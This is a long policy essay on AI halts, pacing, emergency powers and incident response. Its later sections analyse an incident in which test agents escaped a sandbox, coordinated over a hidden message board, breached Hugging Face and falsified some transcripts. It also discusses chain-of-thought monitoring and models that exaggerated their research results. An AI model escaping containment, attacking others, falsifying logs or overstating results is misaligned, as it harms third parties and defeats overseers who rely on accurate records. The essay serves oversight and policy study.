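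Events after the July attack give this reply some support. Employees of rival companies published *Pacing the Frontier* the same month. In September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. It isn't clear how much the attack contributed to the hotline, and neither the hotline nor the publication limits anyone's research. Small warnings may therefore be enough to get governments talking, but there is no evidence yet that they lead governments to slow AI development.

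### Could a halt end safely?

Another problem with a halt is how to end it. According to *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026), stopping AI progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. For example, chipmakers might keep improving their products during the halt, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended. This could cause the sudden jump in capabilities that the halt was supposed to prevent. A country that cheated might also have overtaken those that complied.

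Somebody would also have to decide when development can resume. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the pause ends when the new agency has its rules and review process. That condition is clear, but the agency could be ready while the models are still unsafe. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a better condition, that development can proceed without catastrophic risk. Nobody currently knows how to prove this, so governments might disagree about it for years or give in to commercial pressure and declare the condition met.

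Defenders of a halt have reasonable answers to part of this objection. Restrictions on research would leave developers with fewer new methods to exploit after a halt. Researchers could also use the time to study current models. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or autonomous agents, whereas current models are an "almost endless gold mine". He offers this as a reason for pacing, but it also supports a halt that leaves current models available for study. This argument would weaken as researchers learned what they could from those models.

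Häggström argues that slowing AI development is riskier than halting it. He imagines someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, without knowing where the edge is. Slowing to 50 doesn't remove the danger, so the driver has to stop. This is convincing if developers would get no warning before building a model they couldn't control. If tests and smaller incidents would give them some warning, slowing down would help, because they would have more time to respond by stopping.

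Pacing avoids the problem of restarting, since development never stops. But Leicht says of pacing that "no one knows what that means" in practice. He expects governments to try it sooner or later, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out better definitions and enforcement by then. Much of that work would also be useful for a halt, because inspectors who can measure how fast a rival is training its models should also be able to tell whether it has stopped.

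## The case against special emergency measures and coordinated slowing

Some people think governments shouldn't arrange a slowdown, however well it could be measured. They include President Trump, technology investors and academics, and they disagree about how dangerous AI is. They make five main arguments, each independent of the others. Most of these apply to pacing but not to a fast response to an incident that has already begun.

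### Slowing gives ground to China

In September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He was open to "guardrails" but didn't describe any.

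On 14 September Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference. Trump called the dangers of AI a "hoax" and said efforts to slow it were politically motivated or a Chinese scheme, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). TechCrunch reported that he also wanted caution and suitable safety measures, provided they didn't stop the industry. The accord he signed two weeks later fits this position, since it calls for safety controls by companies but sets no limit on speed.

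David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, has a more detailed position:

- Companies may slow down voluntarily. He told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it".
- They should not get an antitrust waiver, which he says they want "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported.
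- The government should not create an approval process that overrides product liability. Sacks calls such a regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. He expects it to leave models queuing for approval and handicap the country against China, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.
- Standards for transparency and auditing are a good idea if the auditors are truly independent of the AI companies, he said in an interview with Bloomberg.

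The first of these points is hard to reconcile with the argument about China. If slowing down lets China catch up, it does so whether Anthropic slows voluntarily or under a law. Sacks may doubt that the companies will slow down.

The argument about China depends on two assumptions: that China would not slow down too, and that the American lead is too small to survive a delay. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected similar objections to *Pacing the Frontier*. Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves, and Adam Thierer argued that a global pacing body would not constrain China and would leave America more vulnerable.

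Supporters of pacing reply that they want both the United States and China to slow down, and that winning the race is worth little if the winner can't control the result. Kahn adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that America won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. These examples suggest that a country can have safety rules and still compete, but labelling content doesn't slow the training of a model.

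The objection would be much weaker if China accepted limits that outsiders could check, or if the United States, which has a large lead in computing power, would still be ahead after a delay of several months. The objection has little force against incident response, because shutting down an escaped system for a few days would barely set the United States back in a race that lasts for years.

### Safety rules protect the largest companies

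Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains influence over its regulator and uses that influence against competitors or the public. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

The columnist Erick Erickson explains how this might work in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). An audit is a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb more easily than a start-up. Suppose an audit costs $5 million. That is 5 per cent of annual revenue for a company earning $100 million, but less than 0.01 per cent for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. Liability, by contrast, grows with the harm that a company's products do.

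Erickson also expects the regulator's advisers to come from nonprofits that Anthropic's investors fund. Sacks makes a similar complaint about METR, the evaluator with staff inside Anthropic, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Erickson's precedent is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carrier in 40 years. He discloses that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column, so its details are worth checking, but the point about fixed costs holds even if they are wrong.

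Anthropic answers that the rules can exempt small companies. Amodei says many of the regulations the company has supported apply only to companies above a certain revenue or level of spending on training, or only to the most advanced models. Kahn accepts that large companies find compliance easier, but notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

Exemptions answer only part of the objection. They protect a start-up while it is well behind the frontier, but it would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor. Open-weight developers may have a harder problem, because even one that can easily afford an audit, such as Meta, cannot monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models, but how much room would depend on the details.

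The argument would look much weaker if new companies kept reaching the frontier after strict rules took effect, and stronger if the leading companies' own staff and funders supplied most of the regulator's experts. There is some evidence so far that companies try to shape the law in their favour, such as the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October. But critics mostly attacked that draft for being too weak, and a company trying to burden its rivals with rules would probably have proposed stricter ones.

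Capture is mainly a concern with licensing and limits that leading companies agree among themselves. A duty to report or switch off an escaped agent would do little to keep competitors out of the market.

### Governments abuse emergency powers and keep them

This objection applies to incident response at least as much as to pacing. An official who can shut down a model at short notice can threaten the company that owns it, and in an emergency others have less time to check the official's reasons. The AI Daily Brief argues that American AI policy depends on a few advisers and the president's mood, though many people in the industry imagine conscientious officials debating the technical details. It warns that once the government has such a power, "it does not come back."

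Opponents can point to early 2026, when the government rejected Anthropic's contract terms and declared the company a supply-chain risk. In *The whole thing was a scam*, the AI critic Gary Marcus calls the declaration absurd and punitive. He argues that the government favoured a rival, OpenAI, which accepted fairly similar terms and had given more in campaign contributions. This is one critic's reading of the motives, and people also dispute whether the June order against Anthropic's models was political. But companies could become afraid to criticise the government even without proof of a bad motive.

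Emergency powers are also likely to last. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than four decades later. An expiry date is weak protection if the person who holds the power can also extend it. The government's control over AI models also grew quickly, from a single order in June 2026 to what Conner called de facto licensing by October.

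The best reply is that this happened without a new emergency law, so refusing to write one doesn't remove the danger of abuse. A law would be safer if it stopped officials from renewing their own orders and courts enforced its limits. This reply would be supported if officials lifted a series of orders once the danger had passed, including orders against companies on good terms with the president.

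The technology analyst Ben Thompson objects to any national or global regime to regulate intelligence, so no safeguard would satisfy him. He would rather take the risk, and writes that "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). This is a disagreement about values, so evidence that regulators behave well wouldn't settle it. His objection is stronger against permanent control over research than against a three-day order to disconnect a model that is attacking a hospital.

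### AI spreads slowly enough for ordinary measures to work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people should not treat AI as something like a separate species with its own superintelligent will. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

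On this view, a new capability changes society only after companies build it into products, people learn to use them, and institutions reorganise their work. The slowest of these steps limits how fast society changes. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Governments would therefore have time to see most problems coming and respond with ordinary regulation.

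Some economic evidence supports this. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo found in October 2026 no financial payoff from AI for American companies outside technology and no sign of faster productivity growth, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). But this evidence covers useful work in large organisations. Attackers don't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only about two days.

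Kapoor and Narayanan have since taken such events seriously. In September they published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), an essay of more than 13,000 words on the July attack and similar incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on a software repository. They describe their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

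Two months later they announced a research organisation to study how society can adapt to AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences, with resilience at its centre and alignment as only one part. They accept that slowing down can buy valuable time, but criticise people who make it the main way to keep society safe. These views are compatible with a brief slowdown while banks and hospitals strengthen their defences.

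Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity in AI progress, for instance through recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues plan to look for early signs of one by regularly giving AI agents long, open-ended research tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. But Amodei wrote in September that AI was already drastically speeding up its own development. If agents start to pass these tests and each generation of models arrives sooner than the last, the case for relying on ordinary regulation will be much weaker.

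Even without a sudden break, ordinary regulation may be too slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and that California did not pass a fairly light transparency law until September 2025. Binding rules would probably take longer. The argument that AI is a normal technology does not count against incident response, which is a large part of resilience.

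### Delay costs lives and weakens defences

In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." For example, if a future model would lead to a drug that saves 100,000 people a year, a six-month delay would mean about 50,000 preventable deaths. Nobody can name the victims, so politicians may give them too little weight.

The calculation assumes that a delay to the model delays the drug by the same amount. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about clinical trials, delaying frontier models by a few months may make little difference to when patients get treatment. Wade (2026) argues in *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* that most companies are nowhere near exhausting what today's technology can do. Amodei concedes that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world."

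Andreessen also compares resistance to AI with Britain's nineteenth-century "red flag" laws, which required a man with a flag to walk in front of a motor vehicle. John Q (2026), in *The red flag (not that one)*, replies that those laws concerned steam traction engines, and that Britain dropped the flag requirement in 1878, before anyone had built a petrol car. Britain abolished its speed limits in 1931. Cars killed more than 7,000 people in 1934, and deaths fell by more than 10 per cent after the government introduced and enforced a 30 mph limit in towns in 1935. This is a good answer to the claim that any limit causes deaths. It is less useful on the pace of AI development, because a speed limit restricts how people drive, not how quickly engineers improve the car.

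The harm to defence is easier to see. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help fend off OpenAI's agents in July, according to the AI Daily Brief, so restrictions on such models could have left it worse protected. Kahn reports that, partly because of the June order, the British government began studying what would happen if it lost access to American models. One concern was that even a short delay could leave British companies more exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks.

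This part of the objection applies directly to incident response, because an order that withdraws a model from everyone also takes it away from the people repairing the damage. Officials should therefore exempt defenders where they safely can. Pacing could help or hurt defenders, since a delay also holds back new tools for attackers. The objection would fail if defenders closed more security holes during a delay than attackers found with existing models. The objection about medicine would fail if laboratories using models several months behind the frontier brought treatments to patients as soon as they would with the newest models.

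### What opponents would do instead

Sacks would rely mostly on liability. In the Bloomberg interview he agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that companies releasing unsafe AI could face civil and even criminal cases. A company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to test carefully or slow down, and no official has to approve its models. Europe is also moving toward liability. Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026 the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim doesn't have to prove the maker was careless.

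Liability works best for harms that are fairly common and small enough for a company to pay for. It would do much less to prevent a catastrophe, because no company could compensate millions of victims and the courts would act only after the harm was done. Product liability may also be a poor fit for the July attack, since OpenAI was not selling the model and Hugging Face had not bought it. Ordinary negligence law might cover the case better.

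Hardening likely targets is the main alternative for people who expect dangerous models to spread whatever governments do. It works against open-weight and stolen models and doesn't need China's agreement. Regulators that already oversee banks, medicines or power companies know what a failure in their own sectors would look like, and could set the standards there. But none of them is responsible for what happens inside an AI laboratory, so they would mostly deal with a dangerous model after it had left the laboratory.

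Some of these measures take hours, such as patching a server, but others, such as replacing old hospital systems or settling a major lawsuit, may take years. The programme therefore assumes that serious harm will arrive gradually, or at least that early incidents will be small enough to learn from. Under the programme, the company that built the model decides how to respond in the first hours of an emergency.

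## How much time would there be to act?

Opponents of special measures expect harm from AI to arrive gradually, while Amodei worries about a catastrophe within a year. Much therefore depends on how much time there would be. A response to an incident has to finish before the harm becomes irreversible, which gives a simple condition:

time to detect + time to notify + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm

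Suppose an AI agent gets out of a test and starts copying its own weights to rented computers. After 48 hours, it has so many hidden copies that nobody could find them all. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Stage | Hours now | Possible improvement | Hours afterwards | Cost | Cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 20 | Automatic monitoring of every agent | 10 | $5 million | $500,000 |
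| Notify | 6 | A hotline with staff on duty all night | 2 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Decide | 18 | A named official and written criteria | 3 | $300,000 | $20,000 |
| Act | 8 | Remote cut-offs in every data centre | 4 | $20 million | $5 million |

The four stages take 52 hours, so the response comes four hours too late. Naming the official and writing the criteria in advance would cut the total to 37 hours and would cost by far the least per hour saved. Better monitoring alone would cut it to 42 hours, which is also fast enough, but it costs much more. Either the hotline or the cut-offs alone would cut it to exactly 48 hours, which is still just too late.

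The actual difficulty of shortening each stage will vary, but the decision is probably the easiest to shorten in most cases, because people can agree on roles and rehearse them without building anything. A faster decision helps only if somebody notices the problem soon enough, and even an instant one would come too late if detection took 50 hours.

The same condition applies to pacing AI development, but over months instead of hours. Detection means noticing that AI research has become dangerously fast, and acting means getting several companies or countries to slow down. The harm becomes irreversible once AI systems improve their successors faster than people can check or stop them.

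### What each position assumes about time

Preparing a measure must also take less time than the warning time, which usually runs from now until the emergency that calls for the measure. Supporters of company action mostly count the warning time from a worrying test result instead, because their measures largely exist already.

| Position | Danger in mind | Warning time assumed | Time to prepare | Time to use |
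|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies act first | A model crosses a threshold in testing | A few weeks after the test result | Frameworks exist; a missing safeguard takes weeks | Hours to withdraw a model |
| Governments prepare for emergencies | Prevention fails and a serious incident begins | One to three years | Months for contacts and drills; well over a year for a secure testing facility | Hours or days |
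| A legal power to stop models | A company refuses to stop a dangerous model | A year or two until very powerful AI, according to Amodei | Several years in Congress, perhaps less in California | Hours for an emergency order |
| An international agreement | AI improves itself faster than people can control | Possibly 6 to 12 months, according to Amodei | Years, if it needs new equipment for verification | Days to take effect, then months or years of slower progress |
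| No special measures | Ordinary harms, and losing ground to China | Years, with small incidents first | Hours to patch a server, years to replace hospital systems | Hours for a patch, years for a lawsuit |

The gap between the time needed and the time available is largest for an international agreement, because one that depends on special chips could come years too late. Diplomats could still agree on a hotline or a draft text within months.

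The legal power has a similar problem, because by Amodei's own estimates a federal law could arrive after the technology it is meant to control. Supporters have to hope Congress moves unusually fast or a state acts first.

To prepare for an emergency, governments could name lead agencies and hold drills within months. But the proposed secure facility would not be ready if the emergency came in the first year of the one-to-three-year window.

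The other two positions are consistent given their own assumptions. Companies can already withdraw a model, although a plan that needs six weeks for new safeguards would not help once an attack has begun. Opponents of special measures have time for slow repairs if harm arrives gradually, but otherwise much of their programme will be unfinished when it is needed.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

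The time available for pacing depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over the work of improving AI. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code, according to Axios, but this doesn't mean that Claude does 80 per cent of the research. According to the online discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at METR, if half of a project is coding and the rest has to keep pace with it, even instant coding can only double the output. Coding ten times faster would raise output by about 80 per cent, because the project would still take 55 per cent of the original time.

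METR measured the overall effect more directly by studying Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, using data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, as well as interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

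This is probably the best evidence for a short warning time, but it is uncertain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times once the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

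METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take this finding on trust. He also writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found what they were looking for. He quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of the year.

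*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the narrower skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The model under test described each experiment to a separate coding agent, which ran it on a single advanced chip and reported the result. The eight tasks covered work such as selecting training data, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

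Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Because there were only eight tasks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. Frontier models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the faster rate continued for a year, efficiency would rise sixteenfold. An attempt by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, so a company could run about 32 attempts for the price of one by an expert.

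Jaffe and Sherburn then put their result into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of it arriving before 2030 rose from 46 to 69 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues and that the research skills they did not measure improve equally fast.

Two founders of Google DeepMind have also forecast that AGI could arrive soon. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November, Digg reported that Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent. Hassabis and Legg know the technology well, but they work for a company that sells it. Their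 forecasts aren't directly comparable, because "minimal" AGI is presumably easier to reach. Neither forecast establishes when the first emergency will come, since the July attack happened without AGI.

### Evidence that there may be more time

Some of the best evidence for slower progress also comes from Jaffe and Sherburn. Models are reaching good answers much sooner, but the quality of their final results, however long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. That is an improvement of about 77 per cent a year, compared with a sixteenfold one.

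The models also succeeded mainly by tuning and combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the submissions by novelty, and it found none with a newly invented component. Real research problems rarely come with a clear score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the models' efficiency roughly halved, though four tasks were too few to rule out chance.

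TasteVal does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth studying. An Anthropic benchmark comes closer: models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5, at its highest effort, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI directly tested whether two AI models could invent a way of further training an AI model that matched a recent human method. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and neither had seen the paper describing the human method.

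On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 15 per cent. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation made their results look better, and then exaggerated their success. People therefore had to check everything, which offsets some of the time that AI saves. Two newer models failed to match the human method even though they had probably learned about it during training.

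This is good evidence that AI could not yet do the whole job alone. In September, METR (2026) similarly judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, although it did substantially better than an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers. But the Epoch test covers a single invention and compares the models with a successful human attempt. Many human researchers with the same budget would probably have failed too.

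AI can also speed up research without inventing anything, if it lets people test their own ideas faster. The acceleration that METR measured happened while models were still failing tests like Epoch's. TasteVal does not establish whether a model that excels at short tasks with quick feedback can also run a long research programme.

Limited compute could slow progress even if AI models become excellent researchers. A large experiment occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and a better researcher may need fewer experiments but cannot avoid them entirely. Jaffe and Sherburn used an existing economic model to study when AI could keep speeding up its own improvement. If AI ran the entire laboratory, it could do so under most of the model's plausible assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to people, it could do so only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once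 experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending.

These results make a warning time of a year or two plausible enough to plan for, but they don't rule out five years or more. The spread of dangerous capabilities is somewhat easier to predict. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model performs about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, then from early 2027 anyone may be able to download a model like the one behind the July attack. It could take longer, because that model was internal to OpenAI and may have been more capable than those on sale. Banks and hospitals would have roughly half a year to repair their systems, which is enough for urgent patches but not for replacing old equipment.

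### Acting without agreeing on a forecast

A trigger is a fact, such as a test result or an incident, that people agree in advance will start a response. Its main attraction is that they don't have to agree on when the danger will arrive. Mengesha and colleagues describe tests used in this way as "tripwires rather than forecasts". For example, someone who expects dangerous AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 could both accept a rule that a company must isolate any model that copies its weights out of a test. The person who expects it in 2045 gives up little by agreeing, because they don't expect the rule to apply for decades.

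Triggers also let governments prepare strong measures without using them too early. Amodei wants rules for the dangers emerging now and the foundations for a faster response if AI later becomes more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" than like aircraft. Governments would need to agree on what would show that AI had reached that point.

But Mengesha and colleagues warn that people may disagree about where a threshold lies or whether someone has crossed it, and that such disputes can block action, as they have in climate negotiations. They add that AI companies publish substantially different thresholds and that nobody can reliably confirm when someone has crossed one.

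Anthropic treats a doubling in the speed of AI progress as a sign of dramatic self-improvement. In August 2026, the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

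In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration already appeared to have been crossed.

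The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to matter for safety, but it can determine whether a company has to act. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is more informative, but whether it requires action depends on the rule. A company that must act only when it is sure of a doubling would do nothing, while one that must act unless it can rule out a doubling would have to act now. A trigger therefore has to include a required level of certainty as well as a number.

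In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

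Slow measurement is another problem. METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date in question. If the TasteVal trend held over that period, frontier models became more than twice as efficient at choosing experiments before the public learned that the threshold might have been crossed in July. In the response-time condition, those weeks count as detection and notification, which come before any decision.

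Good measurements may also become harder to get. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A rule triggered by a test score is of little use if the test can't distinguish a model just above that score from one far beyond it.

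Triggers are therefore most useful for incidents, because people can usually establish whether a model left its test environment or entered another company's servers. A trigger for pacing needs more careful drafting, because companies would have to agree on the measure, on an independent group to apply it, and on what happens while the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a short delay could begin automatically when evaluators could no longer rule out a doubling, and end when they could rule it out again. Companies would probably resist this rule, because they would sometimes have to wait when there was no danger. But without such a default, a company could continue for as long as the evidence was in dispute.

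## Would anyone notice, and tell the others, in time?

A trigger works only if somebody notices the event meant to set it off. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July 2026, but OpenAI did not realise this until 20 July. By then Hugging Face had stopped the attack, reported it to law enforcement and told the public, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find weaknesses in software and exploit them. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no internet access. The agents could download software packages from a server inside the company, and they found ways to use that server to reach the internet and leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*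 (2026).

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the break-in, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
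- On 5 July, after the package server had crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and told its maker about the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the early hours of 8 July agents were back on the internet.

The first of these warnings came 46 days before the break-in, which was plenty of time to act. One team had seen the message board in May and responders had come across it in June, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about it. They treated the crash as an ordinary security problem, repaired the flaw, and restarted the tests. The repair was of limited use because the agents were still looking for other flaws.

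Of the steps in the response-time condition, detection had therefore at least partly succeeded, but notification and decision had failed, all within one company. A government hotline would have made little difference unless somebody at OpenAI had recognised there was something to report.

### From the break-in to the public reports

The times in this table are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The time of the last recovered action comes from Hugging Face's technical timeline.

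| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July | Agents find exposed login credentials for Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives up confidential data |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action by the agents; Hugging Face cuts off their access that day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
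| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym tests |
| 20 July | The companies discover that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly confirms its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

These dates give the following delays:

| Stage | Delay |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face detects the attack and cuts it off | About 58 hours from the first leak |
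| Hugging Face tells the public | 3 days from the cut-off |
| OpenAI detects suspicious activity | 8 days and 7 hours from the first leak |
| OpenAI starts stopping the tests | 5 hours and 34 minutes from its alert |
| OpenAI connects the alert to Hugging Face | About a day from its alert |
| OpenAI tells the public | A day after making the connection |
| OpenAI publishes a full account | 36 days after telling the public |

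OpenAI began stopping the tests about 205 hours after the first leak, and detection took up 97 per cent of that time. Noticing the attack when it began would have saved more than a week, compared with a few hours at most from faster decisions on 19 July.

Even this late detection depended partly on luck. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because someone had used them to attack it (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken considerably longer to learn of the attack on Hugging Face.

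Hugging Face noticed much sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July. The attack happened mostly over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend alerts had been slower.

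Containment also took longer than it first appeared. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. It stopped all training and use of the main model's derivatives on 25 July, then found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI was cooperating and searching for its own models on its own computers, so a government trying to find copies elsewhere should expect to need longer.

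OpenAI has not named one of the outside services the agents used, and its report leaves out the exact prompt they received (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The technical report describes notices to Hugging Face and to the maker of the package server, but none to any public authority. Hugging Face told law enforcement but has not said which agency. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint once it knew who was responsible.

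### What the companies could have told each other

By 20 July, Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI's agents had used. If Hugging Face already had this information when OpenAI made its customer enquiry on 17 July, comparing technical records that day could have revealed the connection three days sooner.

AI companies could make such comparisons routine. A victim of an AI-driven attack would send every frontier company a list of the addresses and accounts involved, and each company would search its logs within a few hours. This would require contacts and a secure way to exchange the list, but no new technology. It would work only if companies kept good logs of both internal tests and customer use.

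Victims also need help analysing attacks. Hugging Face first tried to study the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It therefore ran an open Chinese model on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted cybersecurity users. Companies could approve likely victims for such programmes before an attack, when there is time to check who they are.

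### What monitoring might have caught

OpenAI already had a system for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an AI model reads the reasoning an agent writes while it works. The system covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not the tests involved in the attack. OpenAI says the version it was running in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and over nine days before the real alert.

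This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from this attack. A better test would be an attack the system's designers had not already studied. The records could also become unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, apparently as experiments. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. These two findings are hard to reconcile, and the discrepancy matters a lot if future agents falsify more.

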